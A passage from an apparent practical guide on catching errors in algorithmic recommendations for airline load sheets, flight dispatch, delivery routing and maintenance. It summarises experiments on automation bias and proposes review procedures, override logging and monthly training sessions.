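| Load planning | The system lists 40 children as adults | The aircraft seems too heavy for a Tuesday |
| Flight routing | A crew has just reported severe turbulence, and the software doesn't have the report | This route is often bad in summer |
| Truck routing | The customer's gate stays shut until ten | The driver usually starts in the north |
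| Maintenance | The alert used readings from a faulty sensor | Most of these alerts are false |

In the example with 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer makes 12 good overrides and 29 bad ones. Suppose they can name such a fact for 10 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones. If the company allows only those 15, and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the review prevents a net 5 late parcels instead of causing a net 17.

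The rule also blocks two good overrides, and this matters more for an aircraft. Suppose an uncaught error does 100 times as much harm as a spoiled recommendation. Allowing all 41 overrides then prevents a net 1,171 units of harm (12 × 100 − 29), while allowing only the 15 that follow the rule prevents 995 (10 × 100 − 5). Staff should therefore be free to hold an aircraft because something looks wrong, even if they can't yet say what, but they should find the fact before changing the load sheet.

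To apply the rule, people need to know what the system has already taken into account. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), whose work the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also describes, found that people tend to give an algorithm's forecast the same weight whether or not they know something it doesn't. Suppose the software expects 400 kg of baggage and a planner expects 600 kg. Splitting the difference makes little sense if the planner is guessing, or if the planner knows that a ski team is on board and the software doesn't. In three experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped them decide when to depart from its forecast.

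### Recording reasons that someone can test

A log that contains only "accepted" or "overridden" can't show whether the rule works. For each override, the person should record the following before anyone knows the result:

- the original recommendation and what they chose instead
- whether the system lacked a fact, had a wrong input, proposed something impossible, or simply seemed wrong
- the fact itself, where it came from, and whether the system already had it
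- what later evidence would show that the override was right or wrong

Someone else should then add the outcome. This can be difficult because nobody sees what would have happened without the override. For low-stakes decisions, such as the order of parcel deliveries, a company can follow only a random half of the overrides for a few weeks and compare the results, excluding overrides that concern safety or an impossible route. An airline can't safely do this with load sheets, but it can check whether the passengers really were children. It should also check a sample of the recommendations that people accepted, since an override log contains none of the errors they missed.

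The company can then calculate what share of the overrides in each group were right. If every override either repairs or spoils a recommendation, the group is worth allowing when that share is above

1 ÷ (1 + cost of an uncaught error ÷ cost of a spoiled recommendation).

The share of overrides that are right must exceed 50% if a wrong override and an uncaught error cost the same, but only about 1% if an uncaught error costs 100 times as much. Small samples can mislead, because if 7 of 10 overrides were right, the true share could plausibly be from 40% to 89%. If 28 of 40 were right, the range narrows to about 55% to 82%, which is entirely above 50% and so justifies that group of overrides when the costs are equal.

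The log also matters for software that learns from its users. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) points out that managers' overrides change the data from which a pricing algorithm learns. Similarly, if drivers always avoid a street, routing software may have no recent travel times for it and keep recommending it. When several drivers give the same reason for avoiding it and someone confirms that reason, the company should add it to the software so the next driver doesn't have to know it.

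## Designing the review step

Override rules are only useful if reviewers notice when a recommendation is wrong. Managers influence whether reviewers notice errors by deciding, before the first review, when they see the recommendation, what appears beside it and who else checks it.

### When the recommendation appears

Decide-first review is one kind of *forcing step*, an interruption that makes people think before accepting what the software proposes. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose before researchers tried the idea on AI tools.

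Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

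| Share who picked the right ingredient | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| AI suggestion with a forcing step | 57% | 27% |

The forcing steps recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, but they didn't significantly change overall accuracy. They probably reduced accuracy when the AI was right. Calculations from the table suggest that people answered about 72% of those questions correctly when they saw the suggestion at once ((0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75), and about 67% with a forcing step. On these rough figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. Load-planning software is wrong far less often, so forcing makes sense there only because missing an error does much more harm than doubting a correct recommendation.

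The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another. Participants rated them as more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately, and those who liked or trusted a version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. So asking staff which screen they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

Professionals may respond differently. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's opinion with the image, and eight had to decide before seeing it.

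| | AI shown at once | Decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

Deciding first took no extra time, but it didn't improve accuracy. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, the radiologists changed their answer only 5% of the time, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they and the AI disagreed. With so few people in each group, the small differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

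Later experiments found a similar trade-off. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Across three experiments, they saw the advice or a similarity score at once, only on request, or only if it contradicted their first answer. None of these changes significantly affected overall performance. The delayed versions could reduce over-reliance, but people then rejected more correct advice.

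*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions as a forcing step. In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. One group first had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group over-relied on the AI significantly less than the what-if group, but neither differed significantly from the group with no forcing step. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions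 group gave less accurate feedback than the group with no forcing step. A manager shouldn't expect a compulsory question to help just because it makes people stop.

Decide-first review works best where a missed error would have serious consequences and the reviewer can make a useful estimate in a minute or so. It also needs a rule for when the reviewer and the AI disagree, because people otherwise tend to keep their first answer. At a load-planning desk, the rule could be that the reviewer checks the cargo documents whenever the two figures differ, whichever figure they believe.

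### One answer, several answers or a critique

Showing people several AI answers doesn't necessarily help them notice when the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but did not rise significantly when it was wrong. They adopted its wrong suggestions 61% of the time.

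Two alternatives are most useful when they differ in a way that matters to the decision, like the routes on either side of a storm in the flight-planning experiment. If both routes go through the same gap, the dispatcher has twice as much to read and still has no backup if the gap closes.

Software can also present evidence and leave the person to test their own idea. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared this with a tool that recommends an answer. People performed similarly with both but made different errors. A recommendation could change how much evidence they wanted before deciding. Comparisons of designs should therefore count missed errors and needless rejections separately.

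A *critiquing system* reverses the usual order, so the person makes the plan and the software flags any problems it finds. If a load planner placed a container of dry ice next to live animals, for example, the software would warn that gas from the dry ice could suffocate them. Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues developed a critiquing system in the 1990s for laboratory staff who identify antibodies in blood.

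A planner who drafts the plan before the software checks it keeps practising the whole task and can compare any objection with their own plan. Drafting takes time, though, and gives a worse starting point when the software is better at searching, as it usually is with routes. The planner may also mistake a lack of objections for approval. For example, if nobody has entered a new dangerous-goods rule, the software won't flag a plan that breaks it.

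*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a "safety net" that asked radiologists to look again when they had judged a scan normal but the AI had flagged it as suspicious. They spent a median of 99 seconds on these scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans the AI left unclassified and 16 seconds on those it marked as normal. The radiologists evidently didn't just dismiss the alerts, though reading time alone can't show how well they judged them.

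*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare the orders in which an engineer and an AI can work on a safety analysis. In one example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards. Letting an AI look for gaps afterwards raises this to 90%, but starting from the AI's list lowers it to 68%. These results depend on inputs that Siddique assumed rather than measured. He assumed that starting from the AI's list sharply reduces the engineer's ability to find hazards missing from it, and that managers cut the analysis time by 40% because the AI produces a draft so quickly. A company can avoid the loss caused by the shorter analysis time by leaving that time unchanged.

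### When an explanation helps

An explanation is useful if it makes the recommendation easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this in five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze.

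If the load sheet for the July 2020 flight from Birmingham had come with the explanation "The system counted 38 passengers as children because their title is Miss," it would have exposed the fault in seconds, whereas "The weight reflects current passenger data" would have given the crew nothing to check.

The time saved can change which checks are worth making. In the earlier example with 1 wrong recommendation in 1,000, a three-minute check was worthwhile only if an uncaught error wasted more than 3,750 minutes. If an explanation cut the check to one minute, the threshold would fall to 1,250 minutes.

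Other explanations mainly change how willing people are to follow the AI. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model changed how often people relied on its predictions but not the accuracy of their decisions.

The same explanation can make people both less and more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer of these changes. But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted it more and held it more responsible for the result, and both were associated with more of these changes. The researchers measured trust and responsibility rather than varying them experimentally, so the causes are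 less certain than the associations.

Leaving some of the work to the reviewer may help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, in which partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts. Hiding part of a load sheet calculation would be risky, since the crew may need the missing part with two minutes left before departure.

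A manager can test an explanation by giving reviewers correct and incorrect past cases, with and without it. A good explanation should help them reject the incorrect cases sooner. If it only makes them approve everything faster, it is better to show the source data instead.

### Confidence figures

Telling reviewers how confident the AI is may not improve their decisions. In the meals experiment, Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants a message such as "The AI is 60% confident" whenever the AI was unsure. These participants did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

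People may pay more attention to a warning symbol than to the number behind it. The veterinary radiologists saw the AI's confidence in each finding, with a red triangle if it was 60% or higher. Fogliato and colleagues found that those who saw the AI's opinion from the start reported 48% of the findings rated from 60% to 65%, but only 20% of those rated from 55% to 59%. The gap was smaller among those who decided first, who reported 40% and 25%. A maintenance tool with a red symbol at 60% could similarly lead an engineer to replace a pump rated 61% and ignore one rated 59%, although the evidence is almost the same.

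Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people followed the same AI more often when the researchers told them its general accuracy was higher. A supplier's claim of "99% accurate" on a slide could therefore increase reliance even if the figure came from another airline's data.

A company should compare the software's confidence figures with actual results before displaying them. Of 200 recommendations marked 95%, about 10 should be wrong. If 30 are wrong, the figure overstates the software's accuracy. Even a well-calibrated figure usually reflects only the uncertainty that the software can represent. The Birmingham system had a fixed rule for the title "Miss", so it had no basis for reporting lower confidence about those passengers.

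It is safer to use the software's confidence to decide which recommendations get a longer review than to treat it as a reason to accept one. Some high-confidence recommendations still need review, or nobody will find the errors among them.

### What reviewers have to answer for

Accountability can reduce these errors, depending on what people are accountable for. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Telling airline pilots they were accountable had no such effect in the 1998 simulator study, perhaps because professional pilots already feel responsible for the aircraft.

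Monitoring how much people use the software is different from holding them accountable for results. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers relied less on AI recommendations when a human resources evaluator could see how much they relied on them. The drop was about as large as if they had overruled 14% of the accepted recommendations at random. If a manager displays each planner's acceptance rate, planners may likewise reject good recommendations to look independent. Praising high acceptance rates would instead encourage them to accept bad ones.

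*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that financial stakes made people override the AI's advice more often and improved their accuracy. In the greenhouse-gas experiment, by contrast, a bonus for the best performers made no clear difference.

In the same research, people without AI advice or stakes declined to answer about 35% of the time. With AI advice they declined 1% of the time, and stakes raised this only to 7%. A reviewer who would otherwise have admitted being unsure may therefore approve a load sheet simply because the screen shows a figure. The screen should have a "can't tell" button that holds the item for further checking, and managers shouldn't treat its use as a failure.

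### Two reviewers at one screen

Adding a second reviewer is a common response to a missed error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether this helps in the early 2000s, with pairs of students and with professional aircrews. The student pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation didn't report and to follow its wrong instructions. Automation bias also persisted in the aircrews, and on-screen prompts to verify the information had no effect.

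A short calculation shows why two people may add so little. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But suppose 15% of errors are impossible to see on the screen, such as women counted as children within a plausible total. Both reviewers miss all of these. To miss 20% overall, each must miss about 6% of the rest, so together they miss

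0.15 + 0.85 × 0.06² = 15.3%.

| Second check | Errors that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| A colleague at the same screen | 153 |
| A colleague using another source, who misses 20% | 40 |
| A colleague using another source, who misses 40% | 80 |

A fairly careless headcount can protect a flight better than a second careful look at the load sheet, because the headcount doesn't depend on the sheet being right. The pilots at East Midlands had separate tablets but took their figures from the same wrong sheet.

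Showing reviewers the same recommendation can also cause them to miss the same error, even when the error is visible. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers gave the right rating 45.5% of the time, and inexperienced readers 19.8%. If two readers saw the same wrong suggestion and their mistakes were otherwise independent, both would be wrong about 30% of the time if they were very experienced (0.545²) and 64% if they were inexperienced.

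Adding reviewers doesn't fix a blind spot they all share. In one of Siddique's examples, three people and an AI analyse a system separately and together miss 12% of its hazards. Almost all of that comes from blind spots that Siddique assumes they share, so a fourth person with the same blind spots would make almost no difference.

Adding a second reviewer increases false alarms as well as salary costs. If each reviewer needlessly stops 3% of correct load sheets, and they stop different ones, together they stop about 6%.

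A company can also bring in the second person only for disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a method in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. In simulations using more than 41,000 human decisions from earlier experiments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. The second person had to decide in roughly a fifth to a half of cases, and the gains were largest when the most skilled people had this role.

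The method helped overall but has a weakness that matters for aviation. Compared with ordinary advice, it was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The cases that fooled the AI often fooled people too, so the second person rejected its wrong answer only 47% of the time. The method suits judgments where the AI is often useful and mistakes in either direction are about equally serious. It could make the review worse when the reviewer's job is to catch rare, serious errors. If the disagreement is about how many passengers are on board, counting them is also better than getting a third opinion.

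### A review procedure for load sheets

Suppose one load controller handles 100 flights in a six-hour shift, the pace that one software supplier advertises. Because a needless stop costs far less than a missed error, the procedure can tolerate some:

1. **Decide first.** Before the final sheet opens, the controller enters the expected zero fuel weight from the flight plan and the passenger count from the cabin crew. This takes one minute.
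2. **Compare.** The screen then shows the load sheet's figures beside the controller's, with the number of men, women and children and a link to the source of each figure. It shows no confidence score and no green tick.
3. **Release or hold.** The controller can choose "release", "hold" or "can't tell", which also holds the sheet. They can't type over a weight. They have to correct the wrong input and let the system recalculate.
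4. **Review some flights in full.** The controller gets ten minutes to trace the figures back to a count or an original document.
5. **Bring in a second person if doubt remains.** This person gets 15 minutes and works from the original documents, without seeing the first controller's conclusion. The aircraft stays at the gate until they have finished.

A full review is required if the weight gap exceeds the airline's tolerance, the flight has diverted, the aircraft type has changed, somebody has edited the load by hand, or the passenger categories look unusual. The system also picks two other flights at random for full review.

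| Work in an ordinary shift | Flights | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Full review for a stated reason | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Full review at random | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| All reviews | | | 220 |

This leaves 140 minutes for phone calls, late changes and any second reviews. If 1 sheet in 5,000 has a serious error and the procedure catches 80% of such errors, the airline spends about 230 hours for each error caught. That is a lot of time, but it may be reasonable if the error could damage an aircraft. An airline whose controllers have no spare time will need to hire more, and should include the cost of hiring them when it decides whether to buy the software.

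The review times must also be workable on a bad day. If storms cause 30 flights to need a full review for a stated reason, those reviews alone take 420 minutes, an hour longer than the shift. Cutting each review to five minutes would weaken it just when errors are most likely. After the 18th such flight, the controller has only an hour left for other work, so the remaining flights should go to a second controller or wait.

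The controller should be responsible for completing these steps and for the accuracy of their entries. Another manager should be responsible for punctuality, so that nobody has to choose between a careful review and their own departure record.

### A review procedure for delivery routes

A parcel company's planner needs a lighter procedure. Suppose the software produces 200 van routes each morning and 2% of them are bad. If the planner reviewed them all, fixing 60% of the bad routes but spoiling 3% of the good ones as in the earlier override example, they would fix about two routes and spoil about six.

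The company should therefore send most routes out without review. Breast screening provides some support for leaving low-risk cases to software. The mammography study calculated that if radiologists had not read the 56.7% of scans that the AI marked as normal, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group. This result was not tested in a trial, and a company should check its own routes before relying on the same approach.

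The planner reviews only about 15 routes, for reasons such as a new customer, a road closure reported that morning, a predicted finish after the driver's shift or a complaint about the same route the day before. Each gets three minutes. The software shows its proposed route immediately, because drawing one by hand first would take too long and probably produce a worse result. It highlights the reason for the review and shows an alternative that avoids the problem. The planner can change the route only by recording a fact that the software lacked or got wrong. If they can't find one in that time, the original route goes out.

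Whether these 45 minutes are well spent depends on how well the reasons pick out bad routes:

| Bad routes among the 15 | Fixed | Spoiled | Review pays if a bad route wastes more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 31 minutes |
| 1.5 on average | 0.9 | 0.4 | 91 minutes |

If a bad route typically causes a 40-minute detour, the review is worth keeping in the first case and a waste of time in the second. To find out which case applies, the planner can spend another 15 minutes a day comparing the plans for five randomly chosen routes with what the drivers reported the day before. If the highlighted routes are no worse than the random ones, the company should change the criteria for choosing which routes to review or stop reviewing routes before drivers leave.

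## Training and practice that keep error-catching alive

A review step can give people the time and documents to catch an error, but they also have to expect errors and be able to recognise them. An employer can warn staff that the software sometimes fails, let them see it fail, or have them do the work without it. In experiments, a warning seems to have the least effect.

### Telling people that the system can fail

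Bahner and colleagues had 23 engineering students run a version of the life-support simulation described earlier, with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. When it first failed to raise an alarm in the main test, 80% of those students did not notice the fault before a reading went far outside its permitted range.

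Because all the students received the warning, the experiment can't show how many would have missed the fault without it. But managers can't assume that staff who have been reminded that software makes mistakes will catch the next one. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", though some kinds of training have reduced the errors.

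Teaching people how AI works may achieve more than warning them, but there is little evidence for this. Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026) argue in *Training Challenges in Human* that pilots should learn what data an AI system uses, how confident it is and how to recognise when it is becoming unreliable. They recommend scenarios in which the AI behaves ambiguously and no answer is clearly right. They did not test whether this training helps pilots catch errors. Such scenarios might teach people to voice their doubts, but instructors also need cases with known answers to test whether people can spot mistakes.

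The West Point study is weak evidence for AI courses because it could not separate the effect of the cadets' AI training from that of their greater skill at the task.

### Letting people see it fail

The other students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment saw the aid miss 2 of 10 faults during training. They had to log every fault they found, and the researchers gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit, so that nobody overlooked the aid's failures. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes. The aid missed two faults in that time and gave one wrong diagnosis at the end.

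| | Warned only | Warned, and saw the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when there was no alarm | 14 | 19 |
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

These percentages are rough because each group had only about a dozen students. Still, the warned-only group seems to have learned about as much from the first real failure as the others did from training. Training lets people learn this from an exercise instead of from a real failure after an aircraft has left the gate.

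Seeing missed alarms did not protect the students from the aid's wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% followed it, in almost equal numbers from each group. On earlier faults, both groups had opened about 60% of the readings needed to verify the aid's answer. Students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of those readings, while those who followed it had opened 49%.

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had earlier shown trainees wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. According to Bahner and colleagues, those trainees then checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only received a warning, but they did not check the system more often when the aid was silent. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. Across three experiments with this simulation, between 20% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis after the aid had worked properly for a period.

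People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed. A load planner who has practised on sheets with missing passengers may still accept one that counts women as children. A maintenance engineer who has seen several false flags may become more careful with flags but no more likely to check an unflagged part. Training needs to include both problems the software fails to report and answers it gets wrong.

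### How long the lesson lasts

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) gives more detail about the experiment with 88 students in which one earlier failure made people less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. Half the students saw the aid fail at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
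|---|---|---|
| 5 (about half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The earlier failure helped overall, but after 20 correct diagnoses the difference was one student. The groups are too small to show that the benefit was wearing off, but the result also doesn't show that it would last through a month of correct load sheets.

The students' checking was more encouraging. Over the two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and the difference did not shrink noticeably. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and recovered slowly.

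Lower trust becomes a problem if people start rejecting good recommendations, as they often do after seeing an algorithm make a mistake. An instructor who shows a planner five faulty sheets in an hour should explain that they were picked for the exercise and that perhaps 1 real sheet in 5,000 has a serious error. The exercise should also include correct sheets, and the instructor should count needless rejections as well as missed errors.

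### Taking the task back for ten minutes

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a similar idea in a flight simulation. In three 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine monitoring for 10 minutes and then handed it back. In another group, only people who had been catching too few failures did so. A comparison group left the automation on throughout.

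All the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did 10 minutes of manual work caught significantly more afterward. The simulation ended 40 minutes after the manual work, so it can't show whether one such period would help for the rest of a six-hour shift. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the benefit probably came from renewed attention.

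A later experiment did not find the same lasting effect. In *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) had 54 undergraduates complete four 25-minute sessions. Half of them repeatedly took over the monitoring for 5 minutes at a time. They caught more malfunctions and responded faster while monitoring manually, but the improvement disappeared when the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short to produce a lasting effect. Jones also tested three levels of reliability with only nine people in each condition, so a modest lasting effect could have gone undetected.

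*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of systems that shift work between people and automation. With these systems, people did better on measures such as noticing critical events and recovering from failures, by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). This means an average person using such a system would do better than about 62% of people in the comparison group. The result only loosely supports spells of manual work, because many of these systems gave people more help when they were busy, which is very different from making them practise.

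None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual performance afterwards; one found no difference, and the other found a slight decline. Johnson also warns that people may fail to step in if they don't realise control has changed hands. An office that tries manual spells needs to make it obvious who is doing each task, for example by having one dispatcher tell another, "I have the fuel checks until three o'clock."

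### Hand-flying and monitoring at airlines

Airlines have more experience with manual practice than freight offices do. In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, in training and on ordinary flights when the workload is low. Its 2022 guidance on flightpath management covers monitoring as well as manual flying. Both documents are advisory, so airlines can set their own policies. Asiana's policy before the San Francisco crash was to use as much automation as possible.

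Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, surveyed 273 pilots at one major airline, all experienced in highly automated aircraft. About 85% said they flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed, while 6% said they turned the automation on as soon as possible after take-off.

The pilots also described habits for monitoring the automation:

- They said each change of automation mode aloud, and some pointed at the display as they did so.
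- They entered an instruction in one place and confirmed on another display that the aircraft had accepted it.
- They compared the arrival time and fuel at each point on the route with the plan.
- They switched to a simpler mode, or flew by hand, when they couldn't tell what the automation was doing.

One pilot ran through six checks whenever the aircraft changed course, speed or altitude: the time, the turn, the throttles, any settings to change, the track and anyone who needed to be told. Many of the pilots had developed their habits themselves, not learned them in training.

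These habits make sense, but Bhana did not measure whether the pilots who used them caught more errors. Respondents may also have described what they intended to do rather than what they did. One respondent, who assessed other pilots' flying for the airline, said most of them did not check the automation against the basic instruments.

Ebbatson found only a correlation between recent practice and hand-flying skill, but it is some evidence that practice helps. Serious accidents are too rare for one airline to tell whether its hand-flying policy prevents them. Hand-flying with the navigation computer still on gives pilots little practice at navigating and diagnosing faults, which the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study found much harder than controlling the aircraft.

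Load planners and dispatchers who want similar practice need to do the thinking themselves, not just drag containers around a screen while the software recalculates the balance.

### Why not do live work by hand?

Manual work can introduce the errors that the software was meant to prevent, as Volz's slide-rule results suggest. Professionals would do much better by hand than those students, but probably still worse than the software. In aviation, some manual work is also impractical. Bhana notes that precise routes, which let more aircraft share the airspace and reduce noise and emissions, depend on automation.

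Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 12 load planners prepares one live load sheet by hand every month. If 1 manual sheet in 100 has a serious error, the 144 sheets prepared each year will contain about 1.4 errors. Software that makes 1 serious error in 5,000 sheets would make about 0.03 in the same number. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in either case, monthly manual practice would result in one extra faulty sheet being sent out about every three and a half years.

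That might still be worthwhile. If the 12 planners each approve 20,000 sheets a year, they will together face about 48 serious software errors a year. Practice that helped them catch even one percentage point more of these errors would stop about one extra error every two years. But they could get much the same practice from past flights without putting anyone at risk.

Practice on past flights lacks the phone calls and time pressure of a real shift. On a quiet day, a planner could prepare a sheet by hand for a live flight while a colleague reviews the software's version, which goes to the crew. If the planner works from the original documents, comparing the two sheets also provides an independent check. The planner shouldn't be responsible for other departures during those 20 minutes.

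Several pilots in Bhana's survey said they disconnected the automation when programming it became too complicated, because flying by hand took less thought. Office staff mostly lack this reason to work manually. For a dispatcher with 20 flights, working out a route by hand takes more thought than using the software, so a busy shift is the wrong time to practise.

### A monthly session

The following plan takes 45 minutes per person each month, within paid working hours. It uses past cases, with the answers hidden:

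1. **Work one case by hand (20 minutes).** The person starts with a rough estimate, then does the full task without the software. They keep the estimate so that they can see whether it would have exposed a large error.
2. **Review five finished recommendations (15 minutes).** Between none and three are wrong, and the number changes each month. Over several sessions, the errors include both answers the software got wrong and problems it failed to report.
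3. **Go through the answers (10 minutes).** For each error, the instructor shows where it entered, which document exposed it and what the person had looked at. If the person rejected a correct recommendation, they discuss that too.

The tasks and feedback depend on the job:

| | Work by hand | Errors to include | What to reveal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load planning | A load sheet, including the centre of gravity | Passengers missing from the sheet, or in the wrong category | The headcount, cargo documents and correct sheet |
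| Dispatch | The fuel estimate, and a route on each side of the weather | A route that depends on a narrow gap between storms, or a fragile plan with no alert | How two experienced dispatchers judged the routes, then what the weather did |
| Maintenance | A diagnosis from the raw readings, and a test to confirm it | A wrong cause, or a defective part with no flag | What the workshop found |

Dispatchers should hear the experienced colleagues' reasons before they learn how the weather turned out. Otherwise they may conclude that a carelessly chosen route was sound because the storm happened to clear.

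The company's own mistakes and published investigations both make good practice cases. The Canberra flight, for example, could become an exercise in which the planner receives the earlier load sheet, the new one and the number of people who got off. Staff should mark every practice document clearly and keep it out of the live system, to avoid a mix-up like the one at East Midlands.

New staff need more than 45 minutes of practice a month. They should learn to do the task by hand on past cases, and pass a test without the software, before they approve its recommendations on their own. After that, they could practise weekly for the first few months. Someone returning from a long absence could take the same test to see whether they need a refresher.

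Between training sessions, staff can easily adopt the pilots' monitoring habits. Whenever the software changes a flight plan, a dispatcher could state what changed, then check the arrival time, the fuel and who needs to know. Dispatchers who follow flights for long periods could also try tracking fuel by hand for ten minutes in the middle of a quiet shift.

### Which parts of the plan have been tested

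No experiment has tested this whole plan, and the evidence for its parts varies:

| Part of the plan | Evidence | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Showing people the software's errors | Experiments with students found fewer missed faults or less acceptance of wrong advice | Whether the effect lasts for a month in professionals |
| Including both wrong answers and missing warnings | In two student experiments, practice with one did not carry over to the other | Which errors each desk should include |
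| Practising the thinking by hand | Pilots lost these skills more than their hand skills | Whether 20 minutes a month is enough to keep them |
| Giving feedback | Volz's students practised without it and did not recover their early losses | How much feedback would have helped them |
| Ten minutes of manual monitoring | One experiment found a benefit afterwards, but another with shorter spells did not | Whether it helps in an office |
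| Saying changes aloud and other monitoring habits | Experienced pilots report using them | Whether they help anyone catch more errors |
| Using past cases | Students made far more errors by hand than with software | How closely practice resembles a busy shift |
| Holding a session every month | SKYbrary recommends this for manual load sheets | The best interval for any of the three jobs |

A company can find a better interval by testing two. For example, it could randomly assign half of its 12 planners to monthly sessions and half to sessions every two months. After six months, it would give every planner the same ten faulty sheets, mixed with correct ones. Each group would have 60 chances to catch an error, so a gap as large as 80% versus 60% in catch rates would probably be real, but a 10-point gap could easily be chance. If the groups do about equally well, the longer interval is the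 sensible choice until a larger comparison shows otherwise.

A small improvement in error-catching is enough to justify the time the sessions take. For 12 planners, they take 108 hours a year, plus the instructor's time. With 48 serious errors a year, raising the share caught by one percentage point would take about 225 hours per extra error caught, close to the 230 hours for the load-sheet review procedure described earlier. Raising it by ten points would cut that to about 23 hours. An office that handles a tenth as many flights per planner would need ten times the improvement to match these figures, so it might reasonably hold shorter sessions and focus on the errors that could do the most harm.

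## Showing that the human check works

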